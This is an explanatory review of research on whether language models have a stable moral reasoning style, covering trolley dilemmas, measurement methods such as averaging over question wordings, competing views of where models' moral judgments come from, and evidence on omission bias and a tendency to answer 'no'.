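# Stability of language models' moral reasoning style under prompting and fine-tuning

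## What a moral reasoning style is and how it is measured

Large language models generate text by repeatedly predicting the next fragment. They run inside chat assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and people ask these assistants moral questions, sometimes as a puzzle and sometimes because they face a real decision. The answers tend to follow patterns; for instance, several chat models favour inaction in dilemmas more than people do. A moral reasoning style is a regular pattern in a model's moral verdicts and in the reasons it gives for them. It differs from moral competence, since a model could consistently favour outcomes over rules and still judge badly.

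Researchers disagree about where a model's moral reasoning style comes from and how easily it changes. It may be a lasting product of training, something a line of instructions can change, or mostly a result of how the question was phrased. Telling these possibilities apart requires a few ideas from moral philosophy and care in deciding what counts as an answer.

### The lever and the footbridge

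A runaway trolley is about to kill five workers. In the lever case, which many papers call the switch case, a bystander can pull a lever to send the trolley onto a side track, where it will kill one worker instead. In the footbridge case, the bystander stands on a bridge next to a very large man and can stop the trolley only by pushing him into its path, which kills him. In both cases, acting kills one person and saves five.

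Utilitarianism, the theory of Jeremy Bentham and John Stuart Mill, requires the act that produces the most well-being, counting everyone's. It is the best-known form of consequentialism, the family of theories that judge acts by their results. Taken at face value, utilitarianism recommends the sacrifice in both cases. Deontological theories, such as Immanuel Kant's, judge an act by rules and duties, some of which hold even when breaking them would produce a better total. Researchers therefore call pulling or pushing the utilitarian answer, and declining to kill the deontological answer.

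Most people do not follow either theory across both cases. Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020), in *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries*, collected answers from 70,000 visitors to a website. On average across countries, 81% would pull the lever and 51% would push the man. In a third case, the loop, the bystander diverts the trolley with a lever but the single worker's body stops it, and 72% would pull the lever. Every country showed the same order. The participants were volunteers, about a third of them young, college-educated men, and 51% is more acceptance of pushing than the usual summary ("people pull but won't push") suggests. Awad and colleagues note that acceptance of such sacrifices has risen over the decades. The gap between the lever and push cases is a safer benchmark for comparing models with people than the percentage in any one case.

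The footbridge dilemma differs from the lever dilemma in two ways. The man's death is the means of saving the five, whereas the lone worker's death was a side effect, and the bystander has to use physical force on the man. Joshua Greene's dual-process theory explains why these differences affect people's judgments. In *An fMRI investigation of emotional engagement in moral judgment* (2001), Greene and colleagues scanned people's brains as they answered both kinds of dilemma, and found more activity in regions then associated with emotion when the dilemma resembled the footbridge. On Greene's account, the thought of pushing someone to his death triggers an automatic aversion that supports the deontological answer, while weighing harms against benefits supports the utilitarian one. Pulling a lever provokes little aversion, so the weighing usually prevails. Greene originally thought the aversion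 was fast and the weighing slow, but later timing experiments often failed to show this, and he now accepts that neither response reliably comes first.

Quinlan and Cohen (2025), in *Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence*, object that the theory's supporters infer a person's reasoning from their answer. They argue that this works only if people reason only in these two ways, each way always leads to the same choice, and nobody makes a mistake. If half of a group pulls the lever, the group could be an even mix of utilitarians and deontologists, but it could just as well be people choosing at random.

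That objection is stronger for language models, because experimenters often have only the models' answers. A model that approves of pulling the lever but not of pushing may have learned that combination of answers from human writing, so the combination is not evidence of two competing processes inside it.

### What a utilitarian answer does not show

The philosopher Guy Kahane, in *Sidetracked by trolleys* (2015), makes a different objection, to the word "utilitarian" itself. He points out that utilitarianism is distinctive in demanding the greatest possible total of well-being and in being impartial, so that a stranger's welfare counts for as much as one's own child's. Someone who would push the man has overruled one rule in one emergency, but may still hold strict rules about lying or property and put family far ahead of strangers. Ordinary morality already gives weight to numbers and lets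 people break a rule to prevent a disaster, so no utilitarian outlook is needed to explain the answer. Egoists, too, set conventional rules aside. Kahane adds that Philippa Foot and Judith Jarvis Thomson introduced the trolley cases as a puzzle within deontological ethics, not to separate deontology from utilitarianism.

Some evidence supports the complaint. In *‘Utilitarian’ judgments in sacrificial moral dilemmas do not reflect impartial concern*, Kahane, Everett and colleagues (2015) gave 194 Americans four footbridge-style dilemmas. Willingness to sacrifice correlated with psychopathic traits (0.29) and with more lenient views of business misconduct such as padding an expense account (0.25). In a further study of 283 people, those who endorsed more sacrifices said they would give slightly less of an imagined $100 bonus to a charity for people in the developing world (−0.12). This last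 correlation disappeared when the researchers controlled for psychopathic traits, but it did not become positive. These correlations are weak and come from online volunteers, and they do not show that a given person who would push is callous, but they make it hard to treat willingness to push as a sign of concern for everyone's good.

*Beyond Sacrificial Harm*, a later paper by Kahane's group, splits the idea into two parts. Instrumental harm is the willingness to hurt some people for the greater good, and impartial beneficence is equal concern for everyone, even when it requires personal sacrifice. A questionnaire based on this split asks respondents to rate nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). *The Greatest Good Benchmark* (Marraffini, Cotton and colleagues, 2025) gave it to fifteen models, most of them from 2023 and 2024. The human comparison group averaged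 3.65 on impartial beneficence and 3.31 on instrumental harm. Ten of the models scored significantly higher than people on beneficence, and nine scored significantly lower on harm. Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro was far from the human average on both, scoring 5.82 on beneficence and 1.65 on harm. Such a model would seem utilitarian from its beneficence score but not from its harm score, and a trolley problem tests only instrumental harm.

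### Verdicts, stated reasons and refusals

A study of moral style can record a model's verdict, the reasons it states, or whether it answers at all. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar (2026) surveyed 69 papers and found that all but one measured verdicts, while 33 asked for justifications. Much of the published evidence does not address stability, because only 28 of the papers checked whether judgments stayed consistent across similar cases or repeated questions, and 13 tested whether a prompt could steer the model towards a different moral outlook.

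The kind of reasons a model gives for a moral decision can depend on whether it gives them before or after deciding. In *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?*, Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2025) wrote 640 dilemmas in which a self-driving car with failed brakes must hit one of two groups. A second language model sorted the reasons in each answer into sixteen types, eight of them consequentialist (such as saving the most lives) and eight deontological (such as treating everyone equally). About 85% of its labels agreed with a human check. Models gave mostly deontological reasons when they reasoned before deciding, but mostly consequentialist ones when they decided first and explained afterwards. At least one of these sets of reasons is therefore a poor guide to what produced the verdict, and possibly both are. The classification is also debatable.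 Samway and colleagues count "save the vulnerable" as deontological, though someone could defend it by its results.

Refusals can distort measurements of a model's moral reasoning style. In *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?*, Himmelreich (2026) asked GPT-4o 100 times whether to pull the lever in a trolley problem. The model answered Yes 14% of the time and No about as often. It refused in 21% of cases and discussed the problem without giving a clear answer in another 48%. Reporting only the 14% would make GPT-4o look firmly deontological. Himmelreich argues that the refusals are a safety reaction to a request for advice and don't express a moral judgment, since the same model said yes 99% of the time when asked whether pulling the lever is morally permissible.

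Declining to advise on a killing is arguably itself a moral stance, and developers may have trained it in on purpose. Himmelreich responds that GPT-4o often apologized and then discussed the dilemma at length anyway, and that its refusal rate on an identical prompt shifted within nine days, which suggests a change in OpenAI's filtering software rather than in the model. Outsiders cannot inspect these systems, so the explanation for the shift is an inference. Either way, counting refusals as a No, or quietly dropping them, changes the apparent style. Samway and colleagues, for example, repeated a question up to ten times until the model gave a usable answer, which is reasonable for a study of reasons but leaves out any tendency to decline.

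### Training and prompting

Developers train a chat model in stages. In pretraining, they adjust the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, until it predicts the next fragment of text well across a very large collection of writing. The resulting model continues text fluently but does not reliably answer questions. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) then trains it to imitate example conversations. In the next stage, preference optimisation, people or another model compare pairs of answers, and training makes the model more likely to produce the preferred kind. One common method first trains a separate model to predict those preferences and uses its scores as rewards. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips that step and trains on the pairs directly.

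Many recent models go through a further stage of reinforcement learning for reasoning. The model writes out long working before it answers, and training rewards successful attempts, typically at mathematics and programming problems where a computer can check the result. A computer can't check a verdict on the footbridge dilemma in this way, so if this stage shifts moral verdicts, it may do so as a by-product of training on other kinds of problems. Developers vary the order and mix of the training stages and seldom publish the details.

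A prompt is text that a user or developer supplies when the model runs, and it does not change the model's weights. An instruction to "reason as a utilitarian" therefore has no effect on a new conversation that omits it. Fine-tuning changes the weights, so it can affect every later conversation without any instruction. Activation steering is an intermediate method that edits the model's internal activity during a run without retraining it. A model's default is the answer it gives when the prompt names no ethical theory, persona or preferred answer, though the wording of the question may still influence the answer.

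### Averaging over wordings

Scherrer, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs*, proposed a measure that deals with this. They begin with the action likelihood, the probability that a model chooses a given action under one fixed wording. Many different replies can express the same choice, so the measure adds up the probabilities of all of them; in practice the researchers draw several replies and count. They then average over a set of equivalent wordings to get the marginal action likelihood:

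p(a | Z(x)) = Σ p(a | z(x)) · p(z), summed over every wording z in the set Z

Here x is the scenario, a the action, and p(z) the weight given to each wording. Scherrer and colleagues used three templates, which asked the model to pick option A or B, to repeat the chosen action, or to say whether one action is preferable to the other. They presented the two actions in both orders, which made six question forms, and weighted all six equally. The equal weights are a convenience, since nobody knows how users typically phrase moral questions. As Scherrer and colleagues acknowledge, other weights could give other results.

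They applied the measure to 28 models using a dataset called MoralChoice. It has 687 low-ambiguity scenarios, in which human annotators agreed that one action was clearly better, such as stopping for a pedestrian rather than hitting him. In the other 680, which are high-ambiguity, both actions have drawbacks. In one of these, a terminally ill mother in constant pain asks for help to die. The scenarios draw on ten everyday moral rules, such as "do not kill" and "do not deceive".

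Three imaginary models could respond differently to an ambiguous scenario posed in six wordings, yet all be assigned an average probability of 0.5 of breaking the rule. The first always breaks the rule under three of the wordings and never under the other three. The second splits its answers evenly under every wording. The third refuses every time. Scherrer and colleagues told models not to refuse and excluded invalid replies, but they entered 0.5 for any wording that produced no valid reply.

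| Model's behaviour | Likelihood under the six wordings | Mean | Average uncertainty within a wording | Consistency across wordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wording decides the answer | 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Undecided under every wording | 0.5 six times | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Refuses every time | 0.5 six times, by convention | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |

All three score 0.5. The two right-hand columns show two more measures from the same paper. Uncertainty is the average entropy of the answers within a wording, which is 0 when the model always gives the same answer to a given wording and 1 when its answers split evenly. Consistency is 1 minus the average divergence of each wording's answers from the overall mean. Together they distinguish a model whose answers depend on the wording from one that is undecided, so a mean is of little use without a measure of spread. Distinguishing indecision from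 refusal also requires the refusal rate.

On the low-ambiguity scenarios, several of the smallest models looked unsure of the obvious answer, but for different reasons. Three old OpenAI models were confident under each wording but gave conflicting answers across wordings, whereas small models from Google and BigScience were consistently unsure.

Later researchers have kept the measure. Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, ran 22 newer models through the same six question forms, ten times each. They also computed a flip rate, the share of scenarios in which a change to the prompt moves the likelihood across 0.5. The flip rate does not measure the size of the change, so a move from 0.49 to 0.51 counts as a flip but a move from 0.95 to 0.55 does not. Sauter and Schirmer therefore also report how many scenarios lie close to 0.5, where a small change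 can reverse the verdict.

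## Three views of where a model's moral judgments come from

A model's moral judgments could be a lasting product of training, an adjustable setting or an effect of the question's wording, and the same flip rate can be consistent with any of these views. Researchers have argued for versions of all three, although few set out to defend a general theory and most make narrower claims.

### Training leaves a lasting disposition

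On the trained-disposition view, training gives a model a moral style that persists under instructions and light further training. *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) traces two biases to the fine-tuning that turns a pretrained model into a chatbot. One is omission bias, the preference for harm caused by inaction over equal or lesser harm caused by action. The other is a tendency to answer "no", which can lead a model to reject an act under one wording of a question and reject its alternative under another.

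The proposed cause of the biases is ordinary preference training, which can be no better than people's intuitions about what makes a good answer. Cheung and colleagues, quoted in 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No*, warn that the intuitions of lay people and developers "can be a bad guide to moral AI". They have stated the causal claim with varying firmness. An earlier version of the paper, *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making* (2024), states that the biases "likely" arise from chatbot fine-tuning, whereas Maier said in an interview for Dolan's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice* (2025) that alignment efforts "induced" them.

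These claims concern where a bias comes from. A one-line instruction could still override a bias that comes from training, so the trained-disposition view also needs a claim that the bias persists. Singh, Williams and colleagues (2026) make that claim in *CORDA*, a benchmark that gives a model a ranked list of moral priorities and checks whether its choices follow the list. They argue that reinforcement learning from human feedback, a reward-based form of preference training, teaches models to avoid outputs that resemble harm. The result looks like deontological ethics because the model avoids harming anyone directly. They argue that when a stated priority calls for direct harm, this learned avoidance takes precedence.

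A model is "value-coincident" if its default merely happens to match the priorities a user wants, and "value-aware" if it can follow those priorities against its default. Suppose a hospital wants a system that never trades one patient's life for another's. A harm-avoidant model would give the right answers even if the hospital's policy had no effect on it, and nobody would notice the problem until the policy changed.

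There is good reason to expect harm avoidance to survive contrary instructions, because developers train for that. People who want harmful help usually ask for it outright, often with a justification, and safety training rewards the model for refusing. An instruction to approve of pushing a man off a bridge for the greater good closely resembles such a request, so a model could resist it regardless of the moral judgment its training would otherwise have produced.

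Singh and colleagues call the default an "inferred behavioural profile" and do not treat it as direct evidence of a moral ranking inside the model. They also acknowledge that some failures may come from how they phrased their instructions. Their experiments use finished models, so the link to safety training is an interpretation of the behaviour. Comparing models before and after that training would test the link more directly. They sort cases into those a model gets right by default, those an instruction corrects, and those an instruction cannot correct. Only the last group supports a claim that the default persists.

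### The style is a setting

The adjustable-setting view holds that instructions, fine-tuning or edits to a model's internal activity can reliably set its moral style. The argument for it is that pretraining text includes writing by utilitarians, Kantians and people who know neither theory, and a pretrained model can continue text in any of these styles. Chat training makes one style the default but need not erase the others, so a small intervention might be enough to elicit another.

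An and Du (2026), in *MoralReason*, distinguish two sources of a model's moral preferences. The model may pick up the user's moral identity during a conversation, which a developer can prevent by removing the relevant context. Other preferences lie in the model's parameters and appear even without that context. An and Du try to change the preferences in the parameters through more training. They agree with the trained-disposition view that earlier training stored something there, but disagree with it about how easily more training can rewrite it.

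An and Du point out that teaching a model fixed answers to a fixed set of dilemmas is easy because the model can memorise them. They set a harder standard, which is that a model that learns utilitarian reasoning on some dilemmas should apply it to unfamiliar ones without a reminder in the prompt. They conclude that training can lead models to "internalize and apply specific moral frameworks to novel situations". "Internalize" is a strong word here, because An and Du formally define a framework as the set of actions that accord with it, and a model could choose those actions for other reasons. They try to address this by also rewarding reasoning in the style of the chosen framework.

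Yuan, Zhang and Kasneci (2026), in *Where Paths Split*, use activation steering, which leaves the model's weights unchanged. They hypothesise that utilitarian and deontological reasoning share some of the model's internal processing up to certain points and then diverge, so a small edit where they diverge can favour one over the other. They also want the control to be calibrated, so that a user who asks for 0.7 utilitarianism and 0.3 deontology gets text that leans in about those proportions. They edit activations partly because they find prompting hard to interpret and its effects hard to predict. A researcher can therefore hold the adjustable-setting view and still consider prompting a poor control.

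The adjustment might change only a model's vocabulary, so that it writes about "aggregate welfare" but reasons as it did before. *Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable* (2026) uses a suitably strict criterion, under which applying a framework counts but naming it, following rules in general or agreeing with its verdict does not. The adjustable-setting view needs evidence that meets a similar standard, because a person can reach a utilitarian's verdict without being a utilitarian, as Kahane argued about the footbridge dilemma.

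### The question produces the answer

According to the no-stable-style view, a model has no real moral leaning to find. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, describe verdicts as "co-produced by narrative form and task scaffolding". By scaffolding they mean how the task is set up, such as which labels the model can choose from, where the instructions appear, and whether the model must give its verdict before or after its explanation.

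Part of their argument is that a contested moral dilemma has no agreed answer. A researcher can treat variation in a model's answers to a sum as error around a known truth, but when its verdicts on a dilemma vary, it is unclear which is the model's real one and which is the error. Every question also has to be put in some form. Asking the model to choose a label invites it to act as a judge, while giving it only a story invites it to act as a sympathetic adviser. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva suggest that the judge is "elicited by scaffolding rather than a stable default behavior".

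Van Nuenen and Sachdeva add a reason why the way a story is told should matter so much. A chatty first-person confession and a formal third-person report may contain the same moral facts, but they resemble very different parts of the model's training text, and the model can respond only to the account it is given. The researchers concede, though, that a change of viewpoint can subtly alter how responsible a character seems, or how prominent the character's intentions are. Some changes of verdict may then be responses to morally relevant information.

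Blandfort, Karayil and colleagues (2026), in *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs*, support part of this view. They object that most benchmarks pose dilemmas without context and treat the resulting choice rate as a stable property of the model. Their method adds a short cue favouring one option, then a matching cue favouring the other. But they describe the instability in models' choices as "directional rather than random", which fits poorly with the idea that nothing regular underlies the answers. They also present the method as a probe of choices, not a measurement of a model's values, so it would be wrong to cite them as showing that models lack values.

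Oh and Demberg (2025) make a narrower criticism in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*. They argue that the layout of the answer options confounded earlier work, whose conclusions therefore "cannot be upheld". This undermines the earlier measurements but does not show that models lack a stable moral disposition. Himmelreich treats the existence of such a disposition as a hypothesis that agreement across differently worded prompts would support. On the rival "eliminativist" reading, models have no stable disposition and construct answers in context, with different prompts activating different modes of reasoning. He writes that he cannot decide between the two from his data.

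### Why a changed answer need not refute a disposition

Psychologists faced a similar problem with people. Someone who is talkative at dinner may be silent in meetings, so few people have any traits if a trait means behaving the same way everywhere. *A Comparative Study of Large Language Models and Human Personality Traits* (2025) explains that Walter Mischel and Yuichi Shoda proposed describing a person by "if-then" patterns instead, such as becoming anxious if under stress or more outgoing if in company. For example, two colleagues might lose their tempers equally often, but one snaps at juniors who make mistakes and the other at managers who offer criticism. Anyone who knows them can predict which one will snap in a given situation, even though their averages are identical.

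Mischel and Shoda explained such patterns by the way a person's expectations, goals and feelings interact with the situation. *Towards Human-Like Interaction* (2026) discusses their account alongside Whole Trait Theory, which links a fairly stable distribution of behaviour to the momentary states that make it up. A model's average over many wordings, reported with its spread, describes the model in much the same way. Social norms and task demands can also lead people with different traits to the same choice, so two models that both pull the lever may have little else in common.

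We can apply the structure of this description to models without assuming that they have personalities. *Personality, Role, and Expressive Style in Large Language Models* (2026) draws the same parallel but denies that its findings imply "personality in the psychological sense". People also show an if-then profile when they approve of pulling a lever to divert a trolley but not of pushing someone off a footbridge to stop it, and this difference is not usually called instability.

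Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, gives a mathematical model in which a fixed profile produces changing answers. Take a dilemma in which weighing costs against benefits favours one course of action. One prompt asks whether the model approves of that course, and another asks whether it opposes it. The probability that the model endorses the course is

approve form: p₊ = σ((θ + m)/s)

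oppose form: p₋ = σ((θ − m)/s)

The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability. The stance θ runs from −1 to 1, with positive values favouring the course. The pull of the question's form is m, which here is positive towards "yes" and negative towards "no". The term s controls how sharply the answers switch between "yes" and "no", and a small s makes them nearly all-or-nothing.

Suppose a model has a weak stance in favour of a course of action (θ = 0.1), a pull towards answering "no" (m = −0.3) and s = 0.2. It endorses the course 27% of the time when asked whether it approves, and 88% of the time when asked whether it opposes the course, where "no" counts as an endorsement. The majority verdict flips although θ, m and s have not changed. On another dilemma where the same model has a strong stance in favour (θ = 0.8), the figures are 92% and over 99%, so the majority verdict holds.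 A flip can therefore show that a dilemma lies near the model's tipping point while revealing little about whether the model has a stance.

Shifts with no repeatable pattern would count against a disposition. To look for a pattern, researchers could first repeat identical prompts to learn how much the answers vary by chance. They could then measure the effect of a given change, such as swapping "approve" for "oppose", on one batch of dilemmas and use it to predict answers to another. If the prediction did no better than chance, or if the effect reversed whenever they reran the test, there would be no profile to find. The conditions in a profile have to be few, general and fixed in advance, because a profile with enough conditions can fit any record of past answers.

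Agreement across forms, by contrast, is evidence of a stable disposition. Huang notes that separate calls to a model share no memory and cannot coordinate, and concludes that agreement across scales and wordings must reflect such a disposition. This conclusion holds for the forms he varies, but he keeps the text of each story fixed, so his results cannot show that the disposition would persist if the stories were retold.

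A repeatable pattern is also not necessarily a moral one. A model that reliably favours "no", or the option printed first, has a disposition in the ordinary sense, but it is a response to the form of the question. The strongest argument for the no-stable-style view is that a moral style should follow moral features of the case, such as who gets hurt and how. Its defenders can therefore accept every regularity of this sort without giving up their view. Both sides can cite the bias towards "no" that Cheung and colleagues attribute to fine-tuning. It is a lasting product of training, if they are right about its origin, but it also makes the verdict depend on the wording.

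### What each view predicts

None of these researchers commits to every prediction in the table. Most of the entries follow from the general views rather than from any one paper.

| Change | Trained disposition | Adjustable setting | No stable style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewording the same question | Clear leanings hold; shifts occur mainly in close cases and repeat on new dilemmas | The default may shift, but verdicts are steady once someone has set a theory | Verdicts shift often and follow the format more than the moral facts |
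| Social pressure | The leaning limits how far a user can push the verdict | An unset model may follow the user; a model set to a theory keeps to it | The verdict depends on the cue's phrasing and may move against it |
| Explicit instruction to follow a theory | The model complies until the theory demands direct harm, then returns to its default | The model complies throughout, including where the theory demands harm | Equivalent statements of the theory produce different verdicts |
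| Narrow fine-tuning | Trained cases change; unlike cases keep the old pattern | The new theory carries over to unfamiliar cases | The change depends on the format of the training examples and fades in other formats |
| Later retraining on unrelated material | The original pattern survives or returns | The chosen theory stays until someone trains in another | Verdicts drift differently under different question formats |

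All three views allow that rewording will change some verdicts, that an instruction will change others, and that fine-tuning will change answers to the dilemmas used in training. Evidence of any of these changes alone is therefore not enough to distinguish the views.

The three views differ on how far a change in a model's moral reasoning extends across cases. A model instructed to reason as a utilitarian might approve of pulling the lever, which many models would do anyway, but still refuse to approve of pushing the man off the footbridge. The trained-disposition view predicts that refusal, whereas the adjustable-setting view predicts that a successful instruction would work in both cases. To test the no-stable-style view, an experimenter would also have to describe utilitarianism in several ways and check whether the footbridge verdict changed with the wording.

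Social pressure is harder to interpret, because a model's readiness to agree with users may come from training. Matched cues like those Blandfort and colleagues use can help by testing whether the model yields equally to users who favour either option. If it does, it has shown a tendency to agree but no particular moral leaning. If it yields in only one direction, and does so again on new dilemmas, the cues may have exposed a leaning that did not appear in its answers to the plain question.

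The trained-disposition and adjustable-setting views conflict only in part. Singh and colleagues say that uncorrectable cases require changes at training time, which is what An and Du propose. A model's moral judgments could stay the same under every instruction and still change after fine-tuning on a few thousand well-chosen examples. The views still differ on whether the new training replaces the old disposition or only masks it. Further training can help settle this if the material contains nothing about harm or ethics. If a model trained to be utilitarian were then trained on spreadsheet formulas, for example, and became harm-avoidant again, its old disposition would have survived the utilitarian training. Ordinary chat training would not work for this test because it could teach harm avoidance again.

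## Which patterns of judgment recur across models

Language models from different developers often lean the same way on moral questions. Many prefer inaction to action, several answer "no" more often than the case warrants, and most reject harming some people to help others. But these leanings vary widely in strength, and some models lack one or more of them.

### Inaction and the word "no"

Much of the evidence for the first two leanings comes from four studies by Cheung and colleagues. They asked models either to advise someone facing a dilemma or to answer as that person would, and compared the answers with people's own choices. Study 1 gave 22 dilemmas to 285 participants from a representative US sample and to GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and the chat version of Llama 3.1. Thirteen of the dilemmas set costs and benefits against a moral rule in realistic situations like assisted suicide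 or whistleblowing. The other nine were collective action problems, which set a person's own interest against the group's, such as whether a household should save water in a drought.

In the moral dilemmas, the models endorsed inaction more often than people did. According to Dolan, they did so whether or not acting would break a moral rule. This distinguishes omission bias from deontology, which gives no reason to avoid an act that breaks no rule.

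In the collective action problems, the models were more altruistic than people, but on the figures 404 Media reports, all of their extra altruism came from cases where helping required no action. An example is someone staying in a job they hate because it helps many people. The models chose the altruistic option 99.25% of the time in these cases and about half the time when it required action. People chose it about half the time in both. A pure preference for inaction would have produced no altruism when action was needed, so the models seem to combine some concern for others with a strong preference for leaving things as they are.

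For Study 2, Cheung and colleagues registered their plan in advance, recruited 474 new participants and reworded the dilemmas into logically equivalent versions. The preference for inaction appeared again, and most of the models also leaned towards answering "no", which people did not. In a dilemma from 404 Media's report, someone is on an important call when a roommate has a serious problem. Answering "no" means staying on the call if the question is whether to leave and help, but it means leaving the call if the question is whether to stay rather than help. A model that answers "no" both times therefore gives opposite advice about the same choice.

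Omission bias and a "no" bias often produce the same answer. To separate them, an experimenter can also change the starting point. For example, the person could already be sitting with the roommate before the call begins, so that helping requires only staying. The table shows how two imaginary models would answer, one that always favors inaction and one that always answers "no".

| Starting point | Question | Always prefers inaction | Always answers "no" |
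|---|---|---|---|
| On the call | Leave to help? | No: stays on the call | No: stays on the call |
| On the call | Stay rather than help? | Yes: stays on the call | No: leaves to help |
| With the roommate | Leave to join the call? | No: stays and helps | No: stays and helps |
| With the roommate | Stay rather than join the call? | Yes: stays and helps | No: leaves for the call |

The two models differ only when the question asks about staying. An experiment that always asks whether to intervene therefore can't tell them apart.

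Study 3, with 491 participants, replaced the historical and medical cases with everyday disputes about subjects such as roommates, pregnancies and family dogs, adapted from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Both biases appeared again. Cheung and colleagues asked about a behaviour and then about its opposite, and measured the gap between "yes" and "no" answers. The average gap was 4.6 percentage points for people and between 9.8 and 33.7 points for the four models. In an earlier version of the paper, Cheung, Maier and Lieder described GPT-4o as an exception that did not tend to answer "no".

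### Concern for everyone without willingness to harm

A model that rejects harmful action could still be utilitarian in other respects. The Greatest Good Benchmark of Marraffini and colleagues tests this by measuring impartial beneficence and instrumental harm separately. Five of its nine statements concern beneficence, such as the statement that it is wrong to keep money one does not need if donating it would do others a lot of good. *Moral Lenses, Political Coordinates* (2026) lists others from the same questionnaire, such as a duty to give up one's own leg if nothing else would save another person's life. The other four statements concern harm, such as whether it is permissible to torture an innocent person if this would stop a bomb from killing hundreds.

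A respondent can agree with the first kind of statement and reject the second without contradiction. Someone might donate most of their income and still refuse to hurt anybody. Chat training could plausibly push a model towards the same combination, since developers commonly want models to be both helpful and harmless, but Marraffini and colleagues did not compare models before and after chat training. Endorsing the sacrifice of a leg also involves no personal loss for a model.

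Averaging all nine statements into one utilitarian score hides these differences. The last column below shows that score, calculated from the averages Marraffini and colleagues report for each kind of statement.

| Respondent | Impartial beneficence | Instrumental harm | Average of all nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human comparison group | 3.65 | 3.31 | 3.50 |
| ChatGPT, June 2023 version | 4.78 | 3.03 | 4.00 |
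| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 5.82 | 1.65 | 3.97 |
| GPT-4, June 2023 version | 3.64 | 2.04 | 2.93 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 3.13 | 2.97 | 3.06 |

ChatGPT and Gemini 1.0 Pro have almost identical total scores, which make both look more utilitarian than people. But ChatGPT was close to the human average on harm, while Gemini rejected nearly every statement permitting harm. GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus also have similar totals, although Claude was far more accepting of harm and less demanding about beneficence than GPT-4.

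The high beneficence scores came mostly from small models. GPT-4 scored the same as people, and Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro scored lower. More models rejected instrumental harm than scored high on beneficence, and all three larger models were less willing than people to accept such harm. But Mistral 7B's willingness to accept it was close to the human average, and Yi 6B's was above average.

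Marraffini and colleagues gave each model every statement under six different instructions, some of which reversed the scale, and repeated every version ten times. They discarded five of the thirty resulting averages because the answers varied more than a cut-off they chose by eye. The human averages came from only 282 people, most of them college-educated, but a survey of 15,420 people in ten Latin American countries found similar averages (3.88 for beneficence and 3.38 for harm). The larger limitation is that newer models have replaced all fifteen models in this benchmark and all four in the studies by Cheung and colleagues.

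### The same patterns in newer models

Lee, Song and colleagues (2026), in *OMIT the Action*, tested thirteen models on 218 scenarios, each in two versions that differ in what will happen if nobody intervenes. In one scenario, a driver has hit and badly injured a deer. In the first version, a friend will put the deer down only if the driver says to, and the question is whether to tell the friend to proceed. In the second, the friend is about to put it down, and the question is whether to stop the friend. Answering "no" leaves the deer suffering in the first version and lets it die quickly in the second. Lee and colleagues count a "no" to both as omission bias.

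The rate ranged from 6% for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash to 55% for Gemma 3 12B, a small model from Google. It was 18% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 25% for GLM-4.6, from the Chinese developer Zhipu. In each of three model families, the larger version had the lower rate. The rate fell from 49% to 11% between the 8-billion-weight and 70-billion-weight versions of Llama 3.1, from 55% to 30% for Gemma 3, and from 27% to 17% for Qwen3.5. Three pairs are too few to establish a general rule about size, and the larger models may also have been trained differently.

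A model that rarely answers "no" to both versions can still be inconsistent. Gemini 2.0 Flash answered "yes" to both in 23% of pairs, which favours intervention regardless of the outcome. xAI's Grok 4.3 answered "yes" to both in 15% of pairs and "no" to both in 12%, so its inconsistent answers leaned, if anything, towards action.

These figures are a poor guide to how often omission bias would appear in ordinary use, because Lee and colleagues chose scenarios likely to provoke it. They had a language model answer as five kinds of moral philosopher, and kept only the scenarios in which at least two of them consistently chose opposite outcomes. The first eight models they tested averaged 30% on these scenarios but 17% on a random sample of all the usable ones. They also did not test people, so the results cannot show whether the newer models have a stronger omission bias than humans.

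Another weakness of the design is that the question in both versions is whether to intervene, as in the first and third rows of the roommate table, so "no" always means inaction. Some of what Lee and colleagues call omission bias may therefore be a tendency to answer "no".

Huang examined that preference more closely in summer 2026. He gave twenty dilemmas from the materials of Cheung and colleagues to ten models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.5. Some models ran with several reasoning settings, for a total of 23 configurations. He varied the order of the answers and sometimes had letters stand for "yes" and "no". This let him separate a preference for a particular word, a preference for the answer printed first, and a tendency to affirm or reject whatever the question proposes.

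The largest apparent biases towards "no" came almost entirely from the word and its position. Reasoning before answering reduced the bias by 0.70 in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and by 0.28 in Claude Opus 5, on a measure where 0 means that opposite wordings produce matching verdicts. GPT-5.4 mini had no detectable bias towards either word, even without reasoning. Gemini 3 Flash was biased towards "no", but a bias towards the first answer largely cancelled this out. An ordinary test would have made both models look unbiased. After Huang corrected for the number of comparisons, 20 of the 23 configurations still had at least one reliable bias, so sensitivity to the form of the question remains common, but the models do not all share a bias towards "no".

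The measured size of these pulls depends on how the question is worded. In OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, the pull towards one kind of verdict reached 0.42 when Huang changed only one word, from "approve" to "oppose". When he instead rewrote the whole question, as Cheung and colleagues had done, the pull was between 0.07 and 0.13 and not distinguishable from zero.

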